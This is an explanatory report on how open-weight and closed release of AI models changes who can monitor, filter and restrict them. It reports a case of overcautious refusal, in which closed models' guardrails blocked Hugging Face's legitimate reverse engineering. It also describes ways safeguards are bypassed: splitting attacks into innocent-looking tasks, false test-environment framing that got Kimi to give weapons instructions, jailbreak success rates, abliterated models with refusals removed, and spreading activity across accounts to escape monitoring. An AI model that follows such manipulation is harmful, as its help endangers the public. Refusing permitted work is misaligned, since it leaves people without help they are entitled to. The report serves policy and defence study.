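# Open and closed AI models: how the way a model is released changes who is responsible for its safeguards

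## What open and closed release mean, and where the safeguards sit

Training a large AI model, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, produces billions of numbers called weights, which determine what the model outputs for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it.

The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, decides who gets a copy. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can monitor how people use the model, refuse access to some of them and change the model later. If it publishes the weights, it gives up most of that control. Protection against misuse then depends on the safeguards the developer built into the model before release and on the people who run the copies. Publication also has safety benefits, since outsiders can examine the model and defenders can use it as they see fit.

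The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or its cloud partners. Everyone else sends requests to the model through a website or an API, which lets other software call it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude models work this way. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI or OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b, has weights that anyone may download, run and modify. An open-source model also comes with its training code and data, or enough information about them, under a free licence. Usage outside this report is looser, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field has no consensus on "open source" and that people misuse the term. The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters for safety work because someone who has only the weights can test and alter a model but cannot examine its training data.

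### The range between closed and open

Solaiman and colleagues treat release as a gradient. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, also describes a continuum of options from fully closed to fully open in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

At the closed end, only the developer's staff can use the model. The next step is to give vetted outsiders access, as Anthropic did in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build working cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic offered it to selected defenders through a programme named Project Glasswing. A public service is more open than this, and a downloadable model is more open still. The terms for downloaded models vary. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as having unrestricted open weights and Google's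 Gemma 4 31B as having open weights with restrictions on use. At the open end, the developer releases all the weights, data and code.

A developer can open up a model in stages. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a first assessment of the model's cyber abilities on 23 July, before the planned date for releasing the weights (CAISI, 2026). Reversing a weight release is much harder than closing a service, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have made.

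Being allowed to download a model is also different from being able to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even in a compressed format, which would cost $200,000 or more before the cost of servers. In its original format it needed eleven. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 of hardware, while a small model distilled from its sister model R1 (trained to imitate the larger one) could run on a personal computer. These prices date from early 2025 and the models are now old, but many people who could legally download a very large model will still use somebody else's machines. The owner of those machines may then be able to apply safeguards.

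### The parties that handle a model

Several parties can stand between the developer and the user, the person who sends the model requests. A hub, of which Hugging Face is the best known, stores and distributes model files. A host runs a model on its servers and sells access to it, whether or not it trained the model. For instance, Epoch AI's table of test results lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 twice, once under its own name and once as run by Fireworks, an American host. A modifier changes the weights of a released model. A deployer builds the model into a product or uses it in its work. For example, a bank might use a model to summarise customer calls.

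One organisation can fill several of these roles. The developer of a closed model is usually also its host, and decides what modification, if any, to allow. Open-weight models tend to involve more parties. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models are often modified and redistributed many times, in several jurisdictions, which gives any single party more chances to introduce harmful behaviour and makes accountability harder to establish.

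Three terms in this report describe what these parties can do to a model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings so that its safeguards fail or it gains harmful abilities. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, without changing the weights.

Jailbreaks threaten both closed and open-weight models. Tampering mainly affects open-weight models, but some developers sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, and Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have demonstrated attacks through such services. The developer of a closed model can at least inspect the training data that customers submit, or stop offering the service.

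### Four arrangements

Knowing whether a model is open or closed is not enough to determine who can apply a safeguard. An open-weight model on a company's servers resembles a closed service in some respects and a private download in others. The comparison therefore needs to cover four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who can log requests, filter them and cut off users | Who can change the weights |
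|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The developer or its cloud partner | The developer, with its partner | The developer |
| Open-weight model on its developer's service | The developer | The developer, on that service only | The developer on its service; anyone in a copy of their own |
| Open-weight model on another company's servers | The host | The host | The host on its servers; anyone in a copy of their own |
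| Private copy | Whoever holds the copy | Whoever holds the copy | Whoever holds the copy |

All the arrangements except the closed service can exist at once for the same weights. If Moonshot bans a customer from its service, the customer can use the same model through a host, or download it and run it without oversight. The ban still has some effect, since switching takes effort and perhaps a lot of hardware, but it stops only customers who are unwilling to switch. A host can see requests that the developer cannot, but it did not train the model and may know less about its weaknesses.

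A copy of a model can count as private even when it runs on someone else's hardware. For example, a customer can run the model on machines rented from a cloud company, which supplies the computing power but doesn't operate the model. The classification depends on who controls the software around the model.

The features that make a private copy of a model hard to supervise are also the reasons many people want one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting that sends no data back to the provider, adaptation to particular tasks, and a dependable base that no provider can change or retire. Private hosting lets a hospital keep patient records in the building, and it also lets a criminal use the model without being monitored by the provider. Some safety research also needs direct access to weights.

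### Built-in and service-side safeguards

AISI sorts protections for open-weight models into model-based, scaffolding-based and procedural ones. The model-based protections correspond to what this report calls built-in safeguards, which lie in the weights. For example, developers train models to refuse certain requests, or remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Scaffolding, roughly the software around the model, belongs with the service-side safeguards, which the model's operator runs: input and output filters, logs, rate limits and account bans. Procedural measures, such as outside audits and staged release, are decisions about the model and can support either kind. AISI also counts identity checks on customers as procedural, but they work only where someone controls access, so this report groups them with the service-side safeguards.

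A closed service layers built-in and system-level safeguards in the hope that one will catch what the other lets through. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this defence-in-depth. The system-level layer can be switched off separately. When CAISI and AISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they tested the closed models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have, to measure the most the models could do. Testers need special permission for this kind of access, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it by default, with only the built-in safeguards remaining.

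Built-in safeguards are part of the model file, so they come with the download, but the new owner can tamper with them. AISI judges that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Removing hazardous material from the training data seems to hold up better, at least for some kinds of knowledge.

Service-side safeguards run on the server and are not part of the released weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues observe that a user who holds the model can trivially disable it. AISI still sees value in such tools against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made parts for companies that build products on the model. A host or deployer can also add its own filters and logs, so an open-weight model can have service-side safeguards wherever somebody operates it for others.

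An ordinary customer who uses an open-weight model through a careful host meets filters much like those of a closed service. The common claim that open-weight models have lost their safeguards is therefore too broad. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, says of these models that "those safeguards are gone" and are effectively meaningless, which is about right for a private copy in the hands of someone determined to misuse it.

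A safeguard that holds does not always improve safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate, CBS News reports, because the guardrails of leading closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the loss of service-side safeguards affects capable systems as well as weak ones. Analysts usually measure the gap by checking how much earlier a closed model reached the same test score as an open-weight model.

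Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capabilities index, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap in index points was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The open-weight models it had tested through most of 2025 were six to ten months behind. AISI warns against extending this result to other abilities. The four-to-seven-month range also slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro was. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier itself.

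Newer figures conflict on whether the gap is closing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that, as of 3 December, 93 days had passed since a closed model reached the score of the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and by this method it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On cyber ability alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October.

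Other estimates are higher. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, a projection based on tighter chip controls and new obstacles to copying closed models' abilities.

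The choice of test probably explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because private testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, and a model looks weaker than it is if the host serves it poorly. Raschka acknowledges a weakness in all comparisons with public closed models, which is that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of the lag, somewhere between two and nine months, and longer for cyber than for general ability on Epoch AI's measures.

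AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders Anthropic admitted found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the model was announced, they judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was also strong at building complete cyberattacks by itself. The team works for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in the comparison. Barry's figure suggests a somewhat longer delay, but even on that estimate, Anthropic's control over access to its model gave defenders only months to prepare. Anthropic can still log and filter requests and ban users on its own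 service, but those safeguards don't apply to copies of GLM-5.3 running on other people's machines.

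## How providers detect misuse, and what they cannot see after a download

A company that runs an AI model for other people receives every request and produces every answer, so it can record both and search the records for misuse. When someone downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer receives no record of its use, so open release weakens monitoring more directly than any other safeguard. Monitoring also misses a good deal of misuse on closed services.

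### From a request to a ban

Monitoring begins with the account. API customers normally supply an email address and a means of payment when they sign up, and the provider can see which network address their requests come from. These details don't prove who a customer is, but they let the provider link one request to another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can also demand proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Providers can also use identity checks to restrict particular abilities, which the next section covers.

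The provider logs requests and answers. Automatic classifiers, often smaller models trained for the purpose, score them for harms such as hacking or weapons work. A high score can block an answer at once or send the conversation for review.

Single conversations often look harmless, so providers also search for patterns across sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but if hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability, somebody is probably collecting training data.

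Human investigators then read the activity and try to work out who the user is and what they were doing. Some leads come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources alongside its own detection tools. If the investigators find misuse, they ban the accounts, pass what they learned to the people who maintain the classifiers and sometimes warn governments or other firms. One Anthropic study of cyber misuse drew on 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure does not measure how many such accounts the company missed.

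### Why most flags are false

Because serious misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, even a good classifier's flags are mostly wrong. If a service had 100 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing one day's flags would take more than 8,300 hours, or a day's work for over a thousand people.

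The provider could make the classifier require stronger evidence before flagging a conversation, but it would then miss more than the ten harmful conversations it already misses. Grouping the flags by account works better. Suppose the service has five million accounts with 20 conversations each, and all the harmful conversations come from five of them. Investigators review an account only when it collects three flags in a day. If the classifier's mistakes are independent of each other, about six innocent accounts reach three flags by chance, while the five harmful accounts collect about 18 flags each. The investigators then have about 11 accounts to review instead of 100,000 flagged conversations.

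Both assumptions in this calculation are generous. Mistakes cluster in practice, because a virologist who asks ordinary questions about viruses may set off the classifier every day. A careful attacker can also spread the 100 conversations over 100 accounts, so that no account reaches three flags. Investigators then need other ways to connect the accounts, such as payment details or timing, and have to keep watching while the attacker continues. A developer can't do this work if it can't see how its model is used after a download.

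### An espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps.

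The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to Claude without the wider context. Each task looked legitimate by itself, so checking requests one at a time would reveal little. Anthropic writes that the sustained activity eventually exposed the operation. At its peak, the group was sending several requests per second.

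By then the group had already broken into a handful of its targets and taken data, and there were signs it had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Anthropic doesn't date the first break-in, so the delay before detection is unknown. Over the next ten days the company mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans cut the group off from those Claude accounts but could not remove it from a victim's network, so the notifications were probably more useful than the bans to organisations it had already entered.

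### The biology cases of 2026

Anthropic published five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The first began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The researchers wanted to find and engineer mutations that would make chikungunya, a virus carried by mosquitoes, spread more easily and escape the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange about the request.

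The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. The operator sent the traffic through American servers to disguise where it came from. Anthropic banned the accounts and told governments and other AI companies. The operator regained access within days, and its developers set the platform to send sensitive biology prompts to other companies' more permissive models. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups.

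In the other cases, much depended on what the classifiers covered. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic judges that these weaker models gave limited help. Another user had the much stronger Opus 5 spend about an hour drafting a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. No classifier blocked it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Two projects on venoms and toxins also met little blocking, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons and these researchers were studying new compounds.

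Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The invented service above assumed that a reviewer who opens a harmful conversation can recognise it. That assumption can fail in biology, where the same experiment may lead to a vaccine or a weapon, so the investigators had to rely on clues about the institution and on the users' attempts to hide.

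Both disclosures come from Anthropic, which sells closed models and chose the 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found. The disclosures are good evidence that monitoring can uncover serious projects, but they don't show what share of such projects it uncovers.

### False accounts, resellers and missing records

Linking requests to a person gets much harder when one organisation controls thousands of accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages and answers with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Resellers ran many of the accounts in large networks. One network managed over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

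Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and request data that matched the public profiles of the developers' staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But Anthropic's September report accuses seven Chinese developers of further campaigns, the largest by Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba allegedly moved its traffic to another.

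These developers compete with Anthropic, so its account of them needs outside support, and there is some. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that two committees of the US House of Representatives cited federal investigations that had found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

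Some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep the content of their conversations. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't read it later. The operator of the chikungunya platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide content, and after the bans the platform's users kept reaching Claude through companies with these agreements. Resale through other clouds causes a similar problem. The distillation networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms, so Anthropic and each cloud company may have had only part of the pattern in their records.

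Attackers can also use a legitimate customer's access. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Other users gave Claude work that looked harmless in each conversation. For example, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles over two weeks in April 2026. Anthropic found that neither the deception nor how the studio made money from it was visible in any single exchange.

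Better records would help with several of these problems but would reduce everyone else's privacy. In the invented service, reviewers who read every flagged conversation would open about 100,000 harmless ones a day. Anthropic's investigation of Moonshot gives an idea of what such conversations may contain. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers believed they were using Kimi. The forwarded material included working passwords from large Chinese companies and surveillance footage of a single person. Those customers had lost control of their data before Anthropic saw it, but Anthropic's investigators could then read enough of it to describe it in a public report. A lawyer might refuse to let a provider keep conversations about clients simply to protect the clients' privacy.

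### What hosts can see

Hosts can monitor open-weight models the way closed providers monitor theirs, but this is harder in practice. A host may have no team that studies misuse. If a user comes through a routing service, which passes requests to many models and hosts, the host may know only the router as its customer. If a user spreads a project over five hosts, each host has a record of only part of it, and nobody can compare the records unless the companies share information.

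A company that keeps records doesn't necessarily use them for safety. Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi, which publishes the weights of its MiMo models and also runs them as a service, saved its users' full conversations and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. If the allegation is true, Xiaomi had the records it needed to monitor misuse and used them for a commercial purpose.

### What remains after a download

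Running a private copy of a model leaves no record with the developer or any host, and a user with something to hide won't keep logs. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, a consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account and stopped the design work, but the finished system kept running on local models.

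Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that a closed developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people its safety warnings are about were never customers. A closed developer can likewise monitor only its own customers. But his second claim is too strong, since the consultant, GTG-1002 and the virologists all used Claude, and some of them went to considerable trouble to do so. They presumably thought it was better than the models they could download. As open-weight models improve, people like them will have less reason to accept monitoring, and Krikorian's argument will become stronger.

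Without request logs, investigators have to work from other evidence. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside researchers have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Those methods still work when weapons designers run a model privately, but they tend to produce evidence only after somebody has built or used something.

Developers and researchers can still get some idea of how widely a model has spread. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. According to longform.social, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counted over 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. CBS News found more than 8,000 models there by searching for "abliterated", a word for models modified to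 remove their tendency to refuse requests.

These figures are poor measures of use. One company's automatic systems may download the same file hundreds of times, while another company downloads it once and gives it to thousands of employees. Some of the 8,000 altered models may have hardly any users. A developer can learn from the count that people can easily obtain a version without refusals, but not who runs it or what they use it for.

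Watermarks can sometimes link a text to the model that wrote it. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the software makes the model choose from one half, the favoured one, more often than chance. A 200-word text without the watermark would contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about seven. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that average, so anyone with the key can be fairly sure that it carries the watermark.

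A watermark that works by favoring certain words suits a closed service because the provider controls the software that chooses the words. Someone with a private copy of the model can leave that software out. A developer can try to train the preference for those words into the weights instead, but the person with the copy may weaken it by training the model further. Even a watermark that survives helps only if the text reaches someone who can check it, which doesn't happen when a criminal reads instructions on his own computer.

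A tester can check whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights or looking for unusual answers that both give. This could help when a company doesn't name the model it built on. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, released its Composer 2 model before disclosing that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). If a company offers its modified model only as a service, outsiders can't compare the weights and must rely on the model's answers. Comparing weights is also little help in detecting distillation, because the new model may share the old one's behaviour without sharing any of its weights. Even when a test correctly identifies the parent model, it doesn't show what people do with the descendant.

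### How much use passes through hosts

Monitoring by hosts could cover much of the activity on open-weight models only if most people use them through hosts rather than running private copies. The best recent evidence comes from a report on Chinese open-weight models that two House committees, Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China, published on 20 November 2026, using data from the American routing service OpenRouter. In August 2026, 60% of the token requests that Americans sent through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026). Tokens are the pieces of text that models process, so the figure measures volume rather than the number of people.

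The 60% figure is the share of open-weight models in OpenRouter's traffic, not the share of open-weight use that passes through hosts. All of that traffic goes to models that a company runs as a service, so it excludes private copies. For this reason, the committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" how widely American companies use Chinese models. OpenRouter's customers may also differ from other users. Krikorian cites Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work.

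An earlier OpenRouter study found that Chinese open-source models accounted for nearly 30% of global use (South China Morning Post, 2025). Comparing that with the 60% would exaggerate the growth, since the later figure covers only American requests and includes open-weight models from every country. Neither study gives the amount of private use, so nobody can calculate what share of open-weight activity a host could monitor.

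The committees had to ask companies directly. They wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and to DoorDash in July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). The companies answered with documents, written submissions and briefings. DoorDash said it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file, and treats the model's outputs as untrusted, Uren reports. Such inquiries can reveal much about private use by companies that cooperate, but they don't reach people who hide that they have a copy.

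## Refusing requests and limiting who gets access

A company that runs a model for other people can refuse their requests and choose its customers. Closed services combine several such restrictions, but most of these no longer apply to private copies once a developer publishes the weights.

### Restrictions on a closed service

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests it should decline, such as how to make a nerve agent, and similar requests it should answer. The model learns a tendency from these examples, so it may still answer a harmful request that is worded unusually.

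An input filter checks the request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. A provider can also screen the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, or look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, recommends combining these checks. If a user writes a request in a code that the input filter can't read, the output filter may still recognise the answer.

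Layering safeguards blocks more harmful requests, but it also blocks more legitimate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that trained refusal, an input filter and an output filter each stop 90% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, only one harmful request in 1,000 gets through all three. The real figure would be higher because attackers look for prompts that defeat every layer at once. If each layer also wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, together they block about 3%.

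The provider prohibits certain uses in its terms and closes the accounts of customers who violate them. Bans also make the other safeguards more effective, because they limit how many times someone can try to get around them. If each jailbreak attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a person who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A ban after 20 attempts reduces that to about 2%. Users can get more attempts by opening new accounts, as many of those Anthropic banned did.

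Access tiers let a provider allow selected customers uses that it refuses the public. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted customers more freedom to use its models for security work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic went further with Project Glasswing, restricting an entire model to selected defenders.

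Tiered access depends on the quality of the vetting behind it. A criminal who steals a vetted customer's API key gets that customer's privileges. Vetting can also exclude people who deserve access. A large bank can easily prove that it has a security team, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no employer to vouch for her.

### What publication does to each restriction

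Anyone with a private copy of a model can choose whether to use its filters. They also have no account that can be banned, so only time and computing power limit how many times they can attempt a jailbreak.

A developer can use access tiers before it publishes a model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai worked on its safeguards. Two weeks is enough to find some flaws, but many organisations take longer to install a fix. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could no longer decide who used the model.

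Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers might in future give some weights only to verified users, for approved purposes. This would keep some limits on who gets access after the weights leave the developer's servers. But every recipient would hold a complete copy, and a single leak could make the model available to everyone.

Licence terms still formally apply after a model's weights are published, but a developer can't enforce them if it doesn't know who is using the weights. A licence can forbid certain uses, and a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will usually comply. A criminal who downloads the model anonymously has little reason to, because the developer can't identify them to sue. Even a known company's use may be hard to check, as Anysphere showed when it was late to disclose that it had built on Kimi.

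People often remove the trained refusals from open-weight models, and Hugging Face hosts more than 8,000 of these "abliterated" models. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Özcan and colleagues write that hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release in 2025, even though OpenAI had delayed the release for extra safety testing.

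They also write that altering these models takes little expertise or money, though they give no figure. Most users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because they can download a version that someone else has already altered.

Removing refusal makes a model answer more requests but doesn't add to its knowledge. If the original model contained little knowledge about making a virus more dangerous, the altered version will give poor advice. Developers are therefore trying both to keep hazardous knowledge out of models and to make refusal harder to remove.

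### How well closed models hold up

Closed models keep all their layers of safeguards, but some companies' layers work much better than others'. FAR.AI tested this in June and July 2026 by trying the same jailbreaks on leading closed models through their ordinary APIs. The team collected 67 techniques, including role play, false claims of authority and requests in code, mostly adapted from public papers, code repositories and forums. These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team tried 1,000 chosen at random and 500 put together by an experienced tester.

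Timm and colleagues used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field. A universal jailbreak is more useful to an attacker than a prompt that happens to work on one request, because a serious project usually needs answers to many questions. To save money, the team tried every attack on a few requests first and ran only the successful ones on the full set.

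| Closed model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise made a great difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok at $24 for cyber requests alone. This figure covers only the search and assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

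Claude and GPT may still have universal jailbreaks, even though FAR.AI found none in 1,000 random attacks. That result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so FAR.AI gives a minimum cost for these models instead of an estimate. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more to run but can work better against strong defences.

The counts for the other two models are more likely to be too low than too high. People checked a sample of 600 results and found that the automatic graders had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The test only covered whether a model gave a harmful answer, not whether the provider would have noticed the attacker and closed the account.

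More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about research at AISI, Davies reports that scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Grok's history suggests that safeguards improve in the areas developers work on. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields.

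This unevenness limits what a careful company can achieve alone. If Claude refuses a request, the person can try Grok, and FAR.AI concludes that overall security depends heavily on the weakest capable models an attacker can reach. This applies to closed models as much as to open-weight ones, although xAI and Google can still add filters to the models they run.

### Weak safeguards in open-weight models

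Tests of open-weight models often measure how well the developer trained the model to refuse requests, without first removing that training. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and ran the model on its own servers with the trained refusal intact.

CAISI first gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but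 less often than other Chinese models.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service and estimated that it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications). Z.ai could have put filters on its own servers, but either it had none for these tasks or they didn't work.

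The two results are compatible if GLM-5.2 mainly responds to stated intentions. CAISI's 30 requests were openly malicious, while a request for a working exploit can come from a criminal or from a company testing its own software. CAISI likewise concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when the malicious purpose isn't stated openly.

CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.7 and the other American models with the filters that ordinary customers face, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between a closed service and a private copy. It doesn't show which company was better at training its models to refuse requests, because the filters may account for many of the American models' refusals.

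Kimi K3 had similar weaknesses before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the model and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

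Mindgard tested an older model, Kimi K2.6. A researcher interfered with the instructions the model receives before a conversation and convinced it that it was in a secure test environment. According to CBS News, Kimi then produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons such as sarin. It still refused some requests, such as how to plan a bombing. It later created an assistant with fewer restrictions, which gave more detailed answers. The process took a week. Mindgard says it told Moonshot and got no reply.

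This is weaker evidence than the government tests, because Mindgard sells protection for AI systems and CBS News gives no success rate or comparison with another model. The attack also didn't change any weights, and FAR.AI used a model's standing instructions in some of its attacks on closed services as well.

### Weak refusal and removed refusal

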